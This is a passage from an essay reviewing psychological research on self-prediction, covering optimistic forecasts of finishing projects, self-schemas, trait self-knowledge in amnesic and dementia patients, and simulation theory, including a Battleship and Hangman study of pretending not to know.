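Politeness is a less convincing explanation when people have to act on their forecasts. Koehler, White and John tested this in *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010), reasoning that people who underestimate how much a reminder or a plan helps them will also fail to use it. The Conversation describes a program for students who were trying to save money while they worked away from campus. Students who filled in a progress report every two weeks came closer to their savings goals than a control group, though both groups had rated their chances the same at the start. Other students, whose savings goals averaged around $5,000, were offered a subscription to the program, and the typical student would not pay more than a dollar. If reaching the goal is worth an extra $100 to someone, a dollar is a fair price for raising the chance of success by one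 percentage point, and the program raised it substantially.

In *Great Expectations*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Wudarzewski found much the same with task reminders. Participants typically benefited from a reminder but would accept the service only if it was free. They based their decisions heavily on how desirable the task seemed, which did not predict whether they completed it. They gave too little weight to how long they would have to wait, which did predict whether they came back. Refusing to pay is ambiguous evidence by itself, because students can set a phone alarm for free. But it agrees with the stated predictions, and the students had no reason to be polite when deciding whether to pay.

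### Whether people forget the obstacles

Poon, Koehler and Buehler tested three explanations for these findings against each other. People might not think about what could go wrong, they might think of obstacles but play them down, or they might judge the obstacles reasonably well and still give their intentions too much weight.

In the first study, an interviewer stopped shoppers at a hardware store and asked those buying supplies for a home or garden project how likely they were to finish it within 30 days. The second study interviewed adults in the Waterloo region of Ontario by telephone. Each named a household task or leisure activity that they hoped to complete within three months but had not yet started or scheduled. Everyone also rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they intended to do it, how likely obstacles in the project itself were to stop them, and how likely other demands on their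 time were to stop them. The interviewers later asked them whether they had finished.

| | Hardware store | Telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who made a prediction | 211 | 314 |
| People who later reported the outcome | 130 | 266 |
| Average prediction | 92% | 67% |
| Actual completion rate | 75% | 31% |
| Level error | 17 points | 36 points |
| Ranking accuracy of predictions (*r*) | .36 | .29 |
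| Ranking accuracy of intentions (*r*) | .22 | .22 |

Nearly two thirds of the shoppers gave their chance of finishing as 100%. Of those the researchers could reach again, 85% said they had finished. If any of them exaggerated their success, the level error was larger than it appeared. Older people were no more accurate, as telephone respondents aged 40 and over overestimated their chances by 38 points and younger ones by 33. People were about as optimistic, and relied on their intentions to the same extent, whether they had named a chore or a weekend away.

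To test whether people are too optimistic because they don't think of obstacles and competing demands, Poon and colleagues had a random part of each sample rate these before making a prediction. If that explanation were right, the ratings should have lowered the forecasts. In the hardware store, the average prediction was 89% with the ratings and 92% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Over the telephone, it was 69% with the ratings and 64% without them, the opposite of the expected direction. Judging by the published test statistics, thinking about obstacles first could have lowered the average forecast by at most about nine points among the shoppers and two among the telephone respondents, and two points is very small compared with a level error of 36.

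The results didn't support the idea that people underestimate obstacles either. Three months later, telephone respondents rated how much obstacles and competing demands had actually affected them. On the ten-point scales, the average rating for obstacles was 5.8 beforehand and 6.0 afterwards, and for competing demands it was 6.3 and 6.5. People predicted the average amount of trouble about right, but they were much worse at predicting how much they would have individually. The earlier and later ratings correlated at only .23 for obstacles and .35 for competing demands.

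Another test covered both ideas. If people neglect or discount what they know about obstacles, a statistical model that combines their predictions with their obstacle ratings should separate finishers from non-finishers better than the predictions do alone. It did not do so in either study. The ratings alone predicted completion slightly, so they contained some information, but people had already taken it into account in their predictions.

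This left the third explanation, that people overweight their intentions. In the telephone survey, each extra point on the intention scale went with a rise of about 8 points in predicted completion but only about 4 in actual completion (calculated from the published correlations). The gap between predicted and actual completion therefore grew with the strength of the intention, from about 11 points at the weakest possible intention to 43 at the strongest on the fitted line. In the hardware store, the corresponding rises were about 9 and 7 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, but nearly 80% of the shoppers had given the top intention rating, which left little variation to study.

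These slopes still compare different people, so they don't show the effect of changing anyone's intention. People might also give similar answers because "how strongly do you intend to?" and "how likely are you to?" sound like the same question, not because they substitute intention for likelihood. Poon and colleagues reply that the predictions identified who would finish somewhat better than the intention ratings did, clearly in the hardware store and less certainly over the telephone. People evidently make a helpful adjustment to the figure suggested by their intention.

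In their third study, the researchers tried a stronger way of making people doubt their intentions. They asked 266 undergraduates to predict whether they would give blood in the next eight months or so. Some first considered a list of things that might prevent them, such as forgetting, being too busy or fearing needles, and another list of things that might help, such as going with friends. These students agreed more strongly that such factors could stop them from donating (5.4 on a nine-point scale, against 4.7 for students who saw no list), but the lists did not change their predictions. The helpful list might have cancelled out the discouraging one in the average prediction, but both gave students reason to rely less on their present intentions, and they relied on them as much as students who saw no list. Each extra point of intention went with about 11 percentage points of predicted probability,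 so the scale from weakest to strongest intention covered nearly the whole range of probabilities. The researchers did not check who gave blood, so the study does not show how accurate the predictions were.

The results suggest that telling people to think about what could go wrong may do little to correct their self-predictions, because their forecasts already include the obstacles they can name. Most of the error probably comes from obstacles they can't name. People can allow for those only by lowering the forecast without identifying a specific obstacle, for instance because they finish about a third of the projects they plan.

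In some cases, people may still mispredict themselves because they forget about obstacles. Poon and colleagues cite a study in which drawing attention to obstacles did reduce optimism about how long tasks would take. The puzzle-piece experiment is different because the students seem not to have seen the presence of bystanders as an obstacle to their own helpfulness, and people asked to list obstacles will leave out any they don't recognize.

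### Predicting from a stored self-image

The trait summaries that Minsky described last longer than intentions. In *Self-Schemata and Processing Information About the Self*, Markus (1977) asked whether people who have such a summary predict their own conduct differently from people who don't. Markus's term is "self-schema", a generalization about oneself, drawn from past experience, that guides how one takes in further information about oneself. A person might agree that they are conscientious without ever thinking of themselves that way. Markus would say that this person has no schema for conscientiousness, and that their agreement is weak evidence of what they will do.

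Markus picked three groups of 16 from 101 female psychology students who had filled in a questionnaire. "Independents" rated themselves as clearly independent and thought the trait important to who they were, and "Dependents" did the same for dependence. The third group gave themselves middling ratings and considered the trait less important. Three to four weeks later, in what looked like an unrelated experiment, the women imagined a group discussion of a controversial issue and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to act in each of several ways. The actions came in matched pairs, such as speaking up at once or hesitating until someone else makes the same point.

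| Group | Average rating for independent actions | Average rating for dependent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Independents | 53.8 | 35.7 |
| No schema | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Dependents | 37.1 | 54.4 |

Women with a schema favored the actions that matched it by 17 or 18 points, and women without one made no distinction. Markus considered whether the women without a schema might have an equally clear picture of themselves as moderately independent. If they did, their answers should have been steady, but they were not. The women described themselves twice, some weeks apart, by choosing from the same adjectives. Their choices were scored for how independent or dependent they were, and the two scores correlated at .82 for women with a schema and .41 for those without.

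Between the two adjective sessions, an experimenter attached electrodes to the women's fingers, gave them a fake test of suggestibility, and told the Independents that they were easily influenced and the Dependents that they were not. Markus divided the women without a schema between the two messages. Women with a schema thought the test described them less accurately than the other women did. They still rated their own suggestibility on the side the test had indicated, by 2.17 points on an eleven-point scale, compared with 2.83 for the other women. The schema therefore weakened the effect of the false result but did not prevent it. Afterwards, the women with a schema chose about as many independent and dependent adjectives as before, but took longer over them, as if checking. Markus did not have the women repeat their predictions, so it is unknown whether predictions resist contrary evidence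 in the same way.

Markus also did not observe any of the women in a real discussion, so the experiment cannot measure level error or ranking accuracy. The Independents may well have spoken up more than the Dependents, and if so, their forecasts were well founded. The experiment shows only a link between two kinds of self-description. Because Markus selected the groups and did not create them, something else about the women could explain both kinds.

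A later abstract on the same idea, *The role of self-schemas in going beyond the information given*, reports that people with a strong self-schema for independence judged another person no differently from people without one when both groups had the information they needed. The two groups differed widely when they had to guess beyond that information. A self-schema seems to fill gaps in what a person knows, even about somebody else, and predictions about the future involve many such gaps.

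Joyce Ehrlinger and David Dunning came closer to changing a self-image experimentally in *How Chronic Self-Views Influence (and Potentially Mislead) Estimates of Performance* (2003). They gave students the same test under two names. Some believed it measured abstract reasoning, which the students generally thought they were good at, and others believed it measured computer programming skill, which they generally thought they were not good at. Students who took the "reasoning" test estimated that they had done better, though their actual scores were no higher. The label changed their estimates by changing which stored self-view seemed relevant.

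This is the pattern of the library example, and it is better evidence than Markus's that a self-image affects judgment, because the students were randomly assigned the label they saw. But they were judging a test they had already finished, not forecasting an action. A forecaster hasn't just worked through the questions, so a self-image might influence a forecast more than a judgment after the fact. A forecaster also has intentions to go by, however, which might reduce the self-image's influence. In another of Ehrlinger and Dunning's studies, women rated their scientific ability lower than men did and thought they had done worse on a science quiz, although they had done about as well. They were also less willing to enter a science competition. A mistaken view of past performance can thus affect what people choose to do next.

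### A fixed image or a passing intention

Few of the experiments fit the view that we predict ourselves from a "stereotyped" self-image. People who use that term suggest that the image is fixed and that we apply it in the same way every time. A forecast from such an image should be the same whatever the person wants that day.

In the survey invitation experiment, adding a sentence about how badly a researcher needed help was enough to raise the forecasts. In the blood donation study, some students rated their agreement with seven favorable statements about donating before they made a prediction, which strengthened their intentions and raised their forecasts. A few minutes with a questionnaire cannot have changed a student's history of giving blood, and is unlikely to have changed a long-standing self-image.

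Markus's results are the best evidence for a fixed image, because self-ratings predicted forecasts made weeks later. Ehrlinger and Dunning's results are good evidence that stored self-views influence judgments, but not that they influence forecasts. The flat 90% in the puzzle-piece study also looks stereotyped, but other students expected to treat a ten-year-old girl more kindly than a fellow student, so their forecasts varied with the situation.

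The two cues may also be hard to separate. Someone who sees themselves as someone who finishes things will probably feel a firm intention when an interviewer asks about the living room, so their intention rating will partly reflect their self-image. An experimenter would have to vary both cues at once to separate them, which none of the studies here did. For example, a charity could present the same afternoon's work as a test of either patience or generosity, make the appeal strong or weak, and count how many people turn up.

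Most self-predictions can therefore be called simplified, but "stereotyped" is too strong a word for them. Intentions and traits are both crude cues, simple enough to avoid the regress, but intentions change from day to day while traits hardly change.

### When a crude cue is good enough

Using such cues can be reasonable. People with stronger intentions did finish more projects, and attending to their dispositions made Osberg and Shrauger's participants more accurate. To forecast better whether they will paint the living room, people might need to spend an hour with a calendar and a list of past projects, and for most of them a better forecast isn't worth that time.

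How much accuracy people give up depends on the case, and the figures from the two project studies allow a rough calculation. A common way to score a probability forecast is to take the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and square it. The average over many forecasts is

mean squared error = *L*² + *s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*

where *L* is the level error as a fraction, *s* and *t* are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, and *r* is the ranking accuracy. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

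The hardware store shoppers score 0.19. That is clearly better than always saying 50%, and nearly as good as the 0.186 of somebody who knew the true completion rate and gave everyone a 75% chance. With the paint already bought and a month to use it, intention was a serviceable guide. The telephone respondents score

0.131 + 0.085 + 0.213 − 0.078 = 0.351

so they would have done better to say 50% every time. The level error alone contributes 0.131. Without it they would have scored 0.22, about the same as giving everyone the true rate of 31%. What people knew about their own particular case was thus worth little here, and their optimism cost them far more.

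People took some account of the difference between the two situations. The telephone respondents' forecasts were 25 points lower than the shoppers', but their completion rate was 44 points lower. Although the samples and projects differed too much for a precise comparison, the results fit the idea that people adjust their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough.

A similar defense applies to stored self-views. Suppose a student believes from long experience that they usually get 8 out of 10 on reasoning tests, and comes out of this one with a vague feeling of having got 5. If the feeling is three times as unreliable as the belief, in terms of variance, the best estimate gives the belief three quarters of the weight:

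0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 = 7.25

A student who thinks the same test measures programming, and expects 4, should estimate 4.25. The two students' estimates would differ by three points on identical evidence, though neither reasoned badly. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths) uses a mathematical model to show that prior beliefs about ability can make even a rational person's self-assessments poorly calibrated. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that low performers seem to misjudge themselves most. In the model, it can also arise because people who are worse at a task are worse at telling which of their answers are right, and a large replication supported this second mechanism.

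The defense works only if the belief is roughly accurate and better information is hard to get. The women who underrated their scientific ability don't meet the first condition. The students in the survey experiment don't meet the second, at least in part, because the researchers had told them whether a reminder would come. They lacked a sense of how much difference the reminder would make. People can seldom learn this, since they don't see how often they would have forgotten without the reminder.

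## Patients who know their traits but not their past

Some of the women in Markus's experiment called themselves independent. They may have remembered a generalization they had already formed, or they may have recalled occasions when they stood up for themselves and drawn the conclusion on the spot. Their answers are consistent with either explanation, but researchers can tell the two apart by studying people who can no longer recall any such occasion.

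Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, name two accounts of how people judge their own traits, the computational view and the abstraction view. On the computational view, someone asked "Are you kind?" retrieves memories of their own acts and works out how well the word fits them. On the abstraction view, they retrieve a trait summary that they formed from such acts long ago. The memories of acts belong to episodic memory, which holds particular experiences, and the summary belongs to semantic memory, which holds general facts.

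Whether people retrieve a stored summary or compute an answer from episodes matters for self-prediction because a summary can be out of date. But retrieving a summary is faster, by five to six seconds on average, according to Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2004), in *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits*.

### Priming experiments

Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus tried to decide between the two views by timing people's answers. They relied on priming, in which one task speeds up a later task that uses the same memories. Participants saw a trait word, such as "polite", and either decided whether it described them or just defined it. They then recalled a particular occasion on which they had been polite. If people judge themselves by remembering polite acts, the judgment should bring some to mind, so recall should be faster after judging themselves than after defining the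 word.

Recall of matching acts was no faster after people judged whether a trait described them. In *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, Klein (2013) reports the same result from over a dozen studies, apart from some exceptions that the abstraction view predicts. In *Decisions and the Evolution of Memory*, Klein, Cosmides and colleagues describe one such exception, in which people judged their mothers. Judging her on a trait sped up recall of matching acts when the trait was moderately typical of her, but not when it was highly typical. Presumably people had seen enough of their mothers' most typical behavior to form a summary of it, but had to think of examples to judge the rest. The exception also shows that the method can detect when people use episodes.

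Still, participants might have used memories of their own acts too faintly or briefly for the test to detect. People with normal memory have both the episodes and the summaries, and no instruction can guarantee that they ignore the episodes. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides concluded that data from such people could never rule out either view, so they turned to patients.

### Knowing a trait without remembering an act

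Five patients are central to this research. The table shows how well each patient's self-ratings agreed across two occasions, and how well they agreed with a close relative's ratings.

| Patient | Condition | Agreement between sessions | Agreement with a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | Head injury | 78% of answers | 73% of answers (mother) |
| W.J. | Concussion, temporary amnesia | Ratings unchanged | – |
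| D.B. | Loss of oxygen to the brain | *r* = .69 | *r* = .64 (daughter) |
| R.J. | Autism | *r* = .86 | *r* = .56 (mother) |
| K.R. | Alzheimer's disease | *r* = .86 | *r* = .31 for the present, .59 for before the illness (daughter) |

After a motorcycle accident in 1981, K.C. could not recall a single event from his life. The psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. and his mother which adjectives on a list described K.C. Some of their agreement would have arisen by chance. If two people each accepted 70% of the adjectives on a yes-or-no list at random, they would agree on 58% of them.

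The better evidence is that K.C.'s personality had changed. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as thrill-seeking and extroverted before the accident and tranquil and reserved after it. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) point out in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* that his self-ratings matched his mother's account of his present personality, not his past one, so he can't have been repeating what he knew about himself before the accident. However, Tulving tested him more than ten years after the accident, and by then his family may have told him how he had changed.

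W.J., an 18-year-old student, forgot roughly her first term at college after a blow to the head. While she was amnesic, she rated what she had been like at college. She did so again after her memory returned a few weeks later, and the ratings did not change. Her ratings of herself at high school and at college correlated only weakly, according to Juskenaite and colleagues. This suggests that she was not just describing her high school self, although she still remembered some events from before college.

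D.B., a 78-year-old man whose heart had stopped while he was playing basketball, had damage to both kinds of memory. When researchers read him 24 cue words, such as "river", he could not recall a real event from his life for any of them. Two healthy people of about his age recalled one for every word. He correctly answered 42% of questions about facts of his own life, compared with their 92%. He also said that British explorers had discovered the Americas around 1812. Yet his self-ratings were almost as consistent as theirs (*r* = .74), and agreed with his daughter's ratings of him as well as theirs did with their own children's (*r* = .62).

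D.B. and his daughter might have agreed only because both credited him with every desirable trait. To test this, Klein and colleagues compared his self-ratings with how the other two participants' children rated their own parents. The average correlation was .30, less than half of the .64 for his own daughter. He also admitted to 14 undesirable traits, such as being prejudiced or ungrateful. A general picture of an agreeable elderly parent could thus explain part of the agreement, but the rest was specific to him. He knew his daughter less well than himself. His ratings of her correlated with her self-ratings at only .23, compared with .61 for the healthy parents.

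K.C. and D.B. had decades to build summaries of their traits from memories of events before they lost those memories. R.J., an autistic man of 21, probably never could build such summaries this way, because his recall of personal events seems to have been poor from the start. His general knowledge was also unusual. His answers to questions such as whether a lemon is sour correlated with other people's at .18 to .33, while theirs correlated with each other at about .8. Even so, his ratings of his own traits agreed with his mother's and a teacher's ratings of him. He described the personalities of his mother, father and brother as almost the same but his own as different, so he was not giving everyone the same description.

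These patients show that people can know their traits without consciously recalling anything they did. They don't show whether healthy people, who have many remembered episodes to consult, also judge their traits without using them. The priming experiments suggest that healthy people do. The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together than either is alone, because the experiments involved many people with normal memories and the patients had no episodes they could have used undetected.

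### A self-image that stopped updating

If a trait summary stops updating, it should keep describing the person as they used to be. This seems to have happened to K.R., a retired school counselor of 76 with severe dementia. She could not name a pencil, and sometimes believed that her late husband was alive. Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003), in *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer’s Dementia*, asked her to rate herself twice, two weeks apart. Her answers were very consistent but bore little relation to how her daughter now saw her and none to how her caregiver did (*r* = −.11).

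K.R.'s family said the disease had changed her personality dramatically, so the researchers asked her daughter and son-in-law to describe her as she was before it. Her self-ratings correlated with her daughter's description at .59 and with her son-in-law's at .79. She also still knew her daughter's traits (*r* = .65), but she had not learned those of the caregiver she had known for two and a half years (*r* = .18). Two healthy residents who had known the caregiver for about as long rated him much as he rated himself (*r* = .73 and .68).

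K.C. updated his view of himself after his personality changed, but K.R. did not. Klein attributes this difference to semantic memory, which was largely intact in K.C. but badly damaged in K.R. Experiments with healthy people suggest that they revise a summary of traits with each new act, without going back over old ones. If so, K.C. could have noticed that he was being quiet and adjusted his view of himself, even though he would soon forget the occasion.

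A later study suggests that K.R.'s pattern is not confined to dementia. In *Who Are You?*, Garland, Vaidya and colleagues (2021) followed seven people whom damage to the medial temporal lobes had left with severe amnesia for new events. The patients filled in the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire on five broad personality traits, over five retest periods in a year. They described themselves consistently, but their caregivers described them differently. The gap narrowed when the caregivers described the patients as they had been before the damage.

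The seven-patient study, with its standard questionnaire and year of follow-up, is better evidence than the study of one patient with a list of adjectives. But both depend on what relatives and caregivers remember. They may remember a patient fondly from before the illness, and patients may think well of themselves, so the two accounts could match partly because both are flattering. Klein and colleagues tested for this with D.B. but not with K.R. The wording of the question can also matter. Tolea and Galvin (2020), in *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, note that people asked about a patient's lifelong personality often describe the person before the disease, while patients may describe themselves as they are now. Among 79 patient-caregiver pairs, most of them affected by cognitive impairment, patients and caregivers agreed only moderately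 on traits such as openness and agreeableness.

Juskenaite and colleagues think the patients may work out their traits when asked, instead of looking up a summary. To decide whether "autonomous" describes them, people could imagine meeting a problem, notice whether they feel inclined to tackle it alone, and answer accordingly. What they call "introspective computation" is a kind of self-simulation that needs no memory of the past, and its answers would automatically follow a change in personality, as K.C.'s ratings did. It would also explain why D.B. knew his own traits better than his daughter's, since he could consult his own inclinations but not hers.

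K.R. is harder for this theory to explain, since imagining her own reactions should have revealed her new personality. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that she could imagine how she would act but could no longer judge how other people would see that behavior. In support, they cite patients with frontotemporal dementia, who are usually unaware of dramatic changes in their personality although their memory is largely intact in the early stages. They also cite Jedidi and colleagues' group study of early Alzheimer's disease, in which patients' descriptions of themselves differed from their relatives' accounts of both their present and their past personality, although an outdated summary should have matched the account of the past.

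On the other hand, K.R. still knew her daughter's traits, which she could not have learned by attending to her own inclinations. She evidently could still use some stored trait summaries, so it is reasonable to think that she used one for herself. The stable, outdated self-ratings of Garland's patients also fit a stored summary better than simulation. Researchers could settle the matter by testing patients soon after a change in personality. Patients who look up a summary should describe their old selves, while those who simulate should describe their new selves at once. Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no such study.

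### A summary with exceptions

In *Decisions and the Evolution of Memory*, Klein and colleagues argue that episodes are worth keeping even if a summary is quicker, because a summary gives only a person's usual behavior, while every decision concerns a particular situation. They imagine someone who thinks of themselves as usually calm but remembers not being calm on the day their university was deciding whether to give them tenure. According to their scope hypothesis, retrieving a generalization also brings up episodes that contradict it, which show its limits. Episodes that agree with the generalization would add nothing.

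They tested this by adding opposites to the priming experiment. People were quicker to recall a time they had been rude after deciding whether "polite" described them than after defining "polite". Deciding did not speed up their recall of a time they had been polite. When people judged their mothers, highly typical traits produced the same pattern. For moderately typical traits, where people probably had no summary, only the matching episodes became easier to recall.

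An invented example shows how an exception can correct a forecast. Suppose someone has arrived on time for 90 of their last 100 dinners, and has stored the summary "I am usually punctual". On that basis, their chance of being on time tonight is 90%. But there is a rail strike today, and they remember that eight of their ten late arrivals were on strike days. If there were ten strike days in all, they were on time on only two of them, and the forecast should fall to

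2 / 10 = 20%

For an ordinary day it should rise to 88/90, or about 98%.

However, the exceptions alone do not show how many dinners fell on strike days. If 40 had, with the same eight late arrivals, the person would have been on time for 32 of them, and the right forecast would be 80%. To tell whether the right forecast is 20% or 80%, they have to know how often they arrived on time despite a strike, and the summary does not bring those episodes to mind. Remembering exceptions can therefore help people decide whether to raise or lower a forecast, but not by how much.

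One result also fits the scope hypothesis less well than Klein and colleagues suggest. The effect appeared even for traits that people thought untypical of themselves. Someone who considers herself rarely rude would be quicker to recall polite acts after the question "Are you rude?", even though those acts fit her view of herself. Perhaps a question about a trait brings up counterexamples to that trait, whether or not they contradict the person's self-view. The wording of a question could then determine whether a person thinks of the cases that would correct their forecast.

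A memory that is easier to recall may still not affect the forecast. If the students in the puzzle-piece study thought of times when they had stood by with others, they didn't use them in their forecasts. They may also have forgotten those times. *Remembering what you did* (Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar, 2026), a review of research on memory for one's own actions, describes experiments in which people divided money between themselves and a partner. The participants later overestimated how much they had given, even when paid to be accurate, because they selectively forgot their selfish decisions. People may keep a flattering summary of themselves partly because they forget the episodes that would contradict it.

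### From traits to particular acts

The studies of these patients compare one description of a person with another. D.B., for example, said that he always tried to be considerate, but none of them recorded whether he was considerate on a given day. A patient may also know a trait without being able to say what they will do next.

D.B. could hardly imagine his own future. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom asked him about events in it, such as when he would next go to a restaurant, and judged whether his answers were plausible. He did very poorly, as he did with similar questions about his past. Yet he could still think about the future of the wider world, according to *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past*. K.C. could not imagine his personal future either. According to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, H.M., another well-known amnesic patient, answered "whatever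 is beneficial" when asked in 1992 what he would do the next day. He mentioned no specific activity and could have given the same answer for any day, though it might fairly describe a cooperative man.

These cases suggest that predicting a particular act takes more than trait summaries, perhaps the ability to picture a scene from remembered details. But amnesia does not always remove that ability. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes two patients, P01 and Jon, who could imagine future scenes although each had lost half the volume of both hippocampi, the structures most closely tied to episodic memory. Both retained some working hippocampal tissue, which may explain why they could still do this. D.B. and K.C. had widespread brain damage, so their trouble imagining the future may have causes other than the loss of episodic memories.

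The patients also differ in how well they know their traits. In 2003, Klein, Cosmides and Costabile wrote that there was no documented case of someone who had lost this knowledge while keeping other parts of the self. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues later tested S.G., who had lost memories of his past after his brain was starved of oxygen (*Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, 2023). He was less certain about his traits than people usually are. People normally remember a trait word better if they have considered whether it describes them, but S.G. did not. His case suggests that losing memories of the past can weaken some people's knowledge of their traits, although his uncertainty doesn't show that he was wrong about them.

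Mazor and colleagues connect self-models to particular acts more directly, proposing that people use a simplified model of themselves to work out what they did, much as they might use it to predict what they will do. Someone looking for lost keys may vaguely remember seeing them in the bedroom but know that they usually leave them in the kitchen. If the kitchen is twelve times as likely as the bedroom based on habit alone, and the vague memory is three times as likely to arise if the keys are in the bedroom as if they are in the kitchen, then the kitchen is still four times as likely, and they should look there first. When the keys turn up in a coat pocket, the person revises the model.

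When people's memory is weaker, their answers about themselves depend more on their self-model. Mazor and colleagues use this to explain confabulation, in which patients sincerely report things that never happened. One patient, B.E., was a shopkeeper who earned extra money by taking stock for other shops. Seven weeks after an operation on a blood vessel in his brain, he was in hospital and repeatedly described stocktakes that he said he had just done or still had to do, often in shops where he had never worked. His self-model produced both the false memories and the false expectations, which were typical of his life before the operation.

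People with Alzheimer's disease more often answer questions about what they did by saying what they usually do. When asked whether they read the paper this morning, for example, they tend to reply that they always do. Mazor and colleagues predict that patients who can best predict their own behavior will cope best with memory loss, because they can work out where they probably left a wallet. The researchers suggest that keeping to a routine might help patients by bringing their behavior closer to the self-model they still have. No trial yet supports this proposal.

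## Philosophical objections: people may simulate or decide instead of predicting

People with severe memory loss may have to answer questions about themselves from a stored self-description, because they have little other information to use. Philosophers have raised two doubts about whether healthy people predict themselves in the same way. First, healthy people can imagine a situation and run their own decision process on it, so they don't need a description of that process. Second, someone who is asked "what will you do?" can often answer by deciding what to do.

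### Trying out one's own decision process

Suppose a friend asks a woman whether she would move to another city for a third more pay. She could consult her self-image ("I'm a homebody"), or she could imagine getting the offer, notice which way she leans, and report that.

Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed the second idea into simulation theory, mainly to explain how people understand each other. On their account, we imagine being in another person's position, run our own decision process without acting on the result, and expect the other person to do what we would do. Predicting oneself should be easier, because the process that the woman runs today is the one that will make the real choice later. Simulation also avoids the size problem, because she can run the process on imagined facts without storing a copy of it.

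Alison Gopnik disagrees. She thinks people understand their own and other people's minds through something like a scientific theory, a set of generalizations about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Part of her evidence comes from young children who open a candy box and find pencils inside. Many three-year-olds then say that another child will expect pencils, and make the same mistake about themselves, saying they expected pencils before they looked. Peter Carruthers holds a related view, that people use their ability to read other minds to interpret their own behavior, circumstances, feelings and inner speech. He argues that self-knowledge feels direct because people don't notice themselves interpreting.

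If Gopnik or Carruthers is right, people have no privileged access to what they will do, though they usually have more evidence than an observer. Voters and their peers were almost equally good at ranking who would vote, which fits this view. The daffodil study seems to conflict with it, because students expected much more of themselves than of others, but Carruthers could reply that students can feel their own good intentions and not other people's, so they were interpreting different evidence. If people predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, the two predictions should be about equal. The gap therefore counts against the idea that these students used simulation to predict others, though they may still have used it to predict themselves.

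### The argument from error

Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and colleagues objected that if people predicted by simulation, their predictions should be more accurate than they are. A simulation runs the real decision process, so it should reproduce the quirks of that process, including ones the person has never noticed. Predictions based on a theory about people will miss any quirk the theory leaves out.

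Nichols and Stich's best-known example comes from an experiment that Ellen Langer published in 1975. Office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar, and some chose their own ticket while others took the one they were given. When the experimenter later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen their ticket wanted about four times as much. People who only hear about the experiment don't expect a difference this large. Nichols and Stich argued that if these people were running their own decision process on the situation, they should feel the same reluctance to sell and predict it. Rebecca Saxe made a broader version of the argument in 2005. She pointed out that people's mistakes about minds are systematic and often look like the results of false beliefs about how minds work.

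Simulationists reply that the imagined inputs were wrong. A wind tunnel will give misleading results about an accurate model aircraft if the engineers set the wrong wind speed. Similarly, reading that somebody chose a ticket may not produce the attachment that comes from choosing one and owning it for days. Without that attachment, the decision process won't produce a higher asking price.

The "wrong inputs" reply is plausible, and it is the main one available for self-prediction. When people mispredict someone else, simulationists can also say that the other person's mind works differently, but that explanation isn't available when people mispredict themselves. However, "wrong inputs" could explain away any mistake. To make the reply testable, simulationists have to say in advance which inputs matter, and predict that errors will shrink as the imagined situation gets closer to the real one.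 The most recent study of unpleasant online work fits this prediction, since participants who had just done the tasks predicted themselves fairly well, though the short wait before the real choice may have helped as much.

### Pretending not to know

A single number or a "yes" reveals little about how a person arrived at it. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) got much more detail by having people act out, move by move, what they would do if they lacked a piece of information. Matan Mazor also co-wrote the review of memory for actions discussed earlier.

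In an online experiment, 1,001 adults each played one of two games. In Battleship, 500 players searched a five-by-five grid for three hidden ships. In Hangman, 501 players guessed the letters of a hidden word. Everyone played five normal games and five pretend games, in random order. In the pretend games they could see the solution the whole time, but had to play as if they couldn't. They could earn a bonus if their clicks and timing resembled those of people who had played without hints.

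| | Normal games | Pretend games |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship: average clicks to find all ships | 15.94 | 16.11 |
| Battleship: variation in misses per game (standard deviation) | 2.60 | 1.61 |
| Battleship: hits faster than misses by | 109 ms | 293 ms |
| Hangman: average wrong letters | 1.94 | 2.80 |
| Hangman: variation in wrong letters per game (standard deviation) | 2.65 | 1.53 |
| Hangman: hits faster than misses by | 386 ms | 297 ms |

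The click counts leave out 20 players who went straight to the ships. The rest took almost exactly as long to find them as in normal games. In pretend games of Hangman, players made about one more wrong guess than in normal games, but they knew which words would have been hard. The number of wrong guesses for each word correlated at .97 between pretend and normal games.

Even the pretenders' misses made sense given what they were supposed not to know. When a player has just hit two adjacent squares, these could be a two-square patrol boat or part of the three-square submarine. Normal players checked for a third square on their next click 52% of the time if the submarine was still hidden, but only 4% of the time if they had already sunk it. Pretenders could see that the ship was a patrol boat, yet they made the same check 22% of the time when the submarine was still hidden and 4% when it was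 not. Like normal players, they also slowed down after a hit and took longest over moderately uncertain guesses. Other participants who watched replays and tried to pick out the pretenders were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

Pretenders were less convincing under statistical analysis. A simple classifier using three summary measures identified pretend games 72% of the time in Battleship and 60% in Hangman. In Battleship, pretenders exaggerated the difference in speed between hits and misses. In both games, they rarely had a very lucky or unlucky game and tended to make the same opening guesses each time. In Hangman, they relied more on common letters such as E and T, even when the category and word length should have suggested other letters.

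Mazor, Firestone and Phillips conclude that people simulate themselves by running a simplified "cartoon" of their decision process, not the process itself. On the purest version of simulation theory, players pretending not to know the solution would have to hide it from themselves and then play normally. Someone who managed this would have lucky and unlucky games like anyone else, and would have no reason to exaggerate their pauses. The solution was also hard to ignore, because it stayed on the screen throughout and Hangman players had to type the word before they began. Some players may still have ignored it, but the main results held without the 42 who mentioned trying to.

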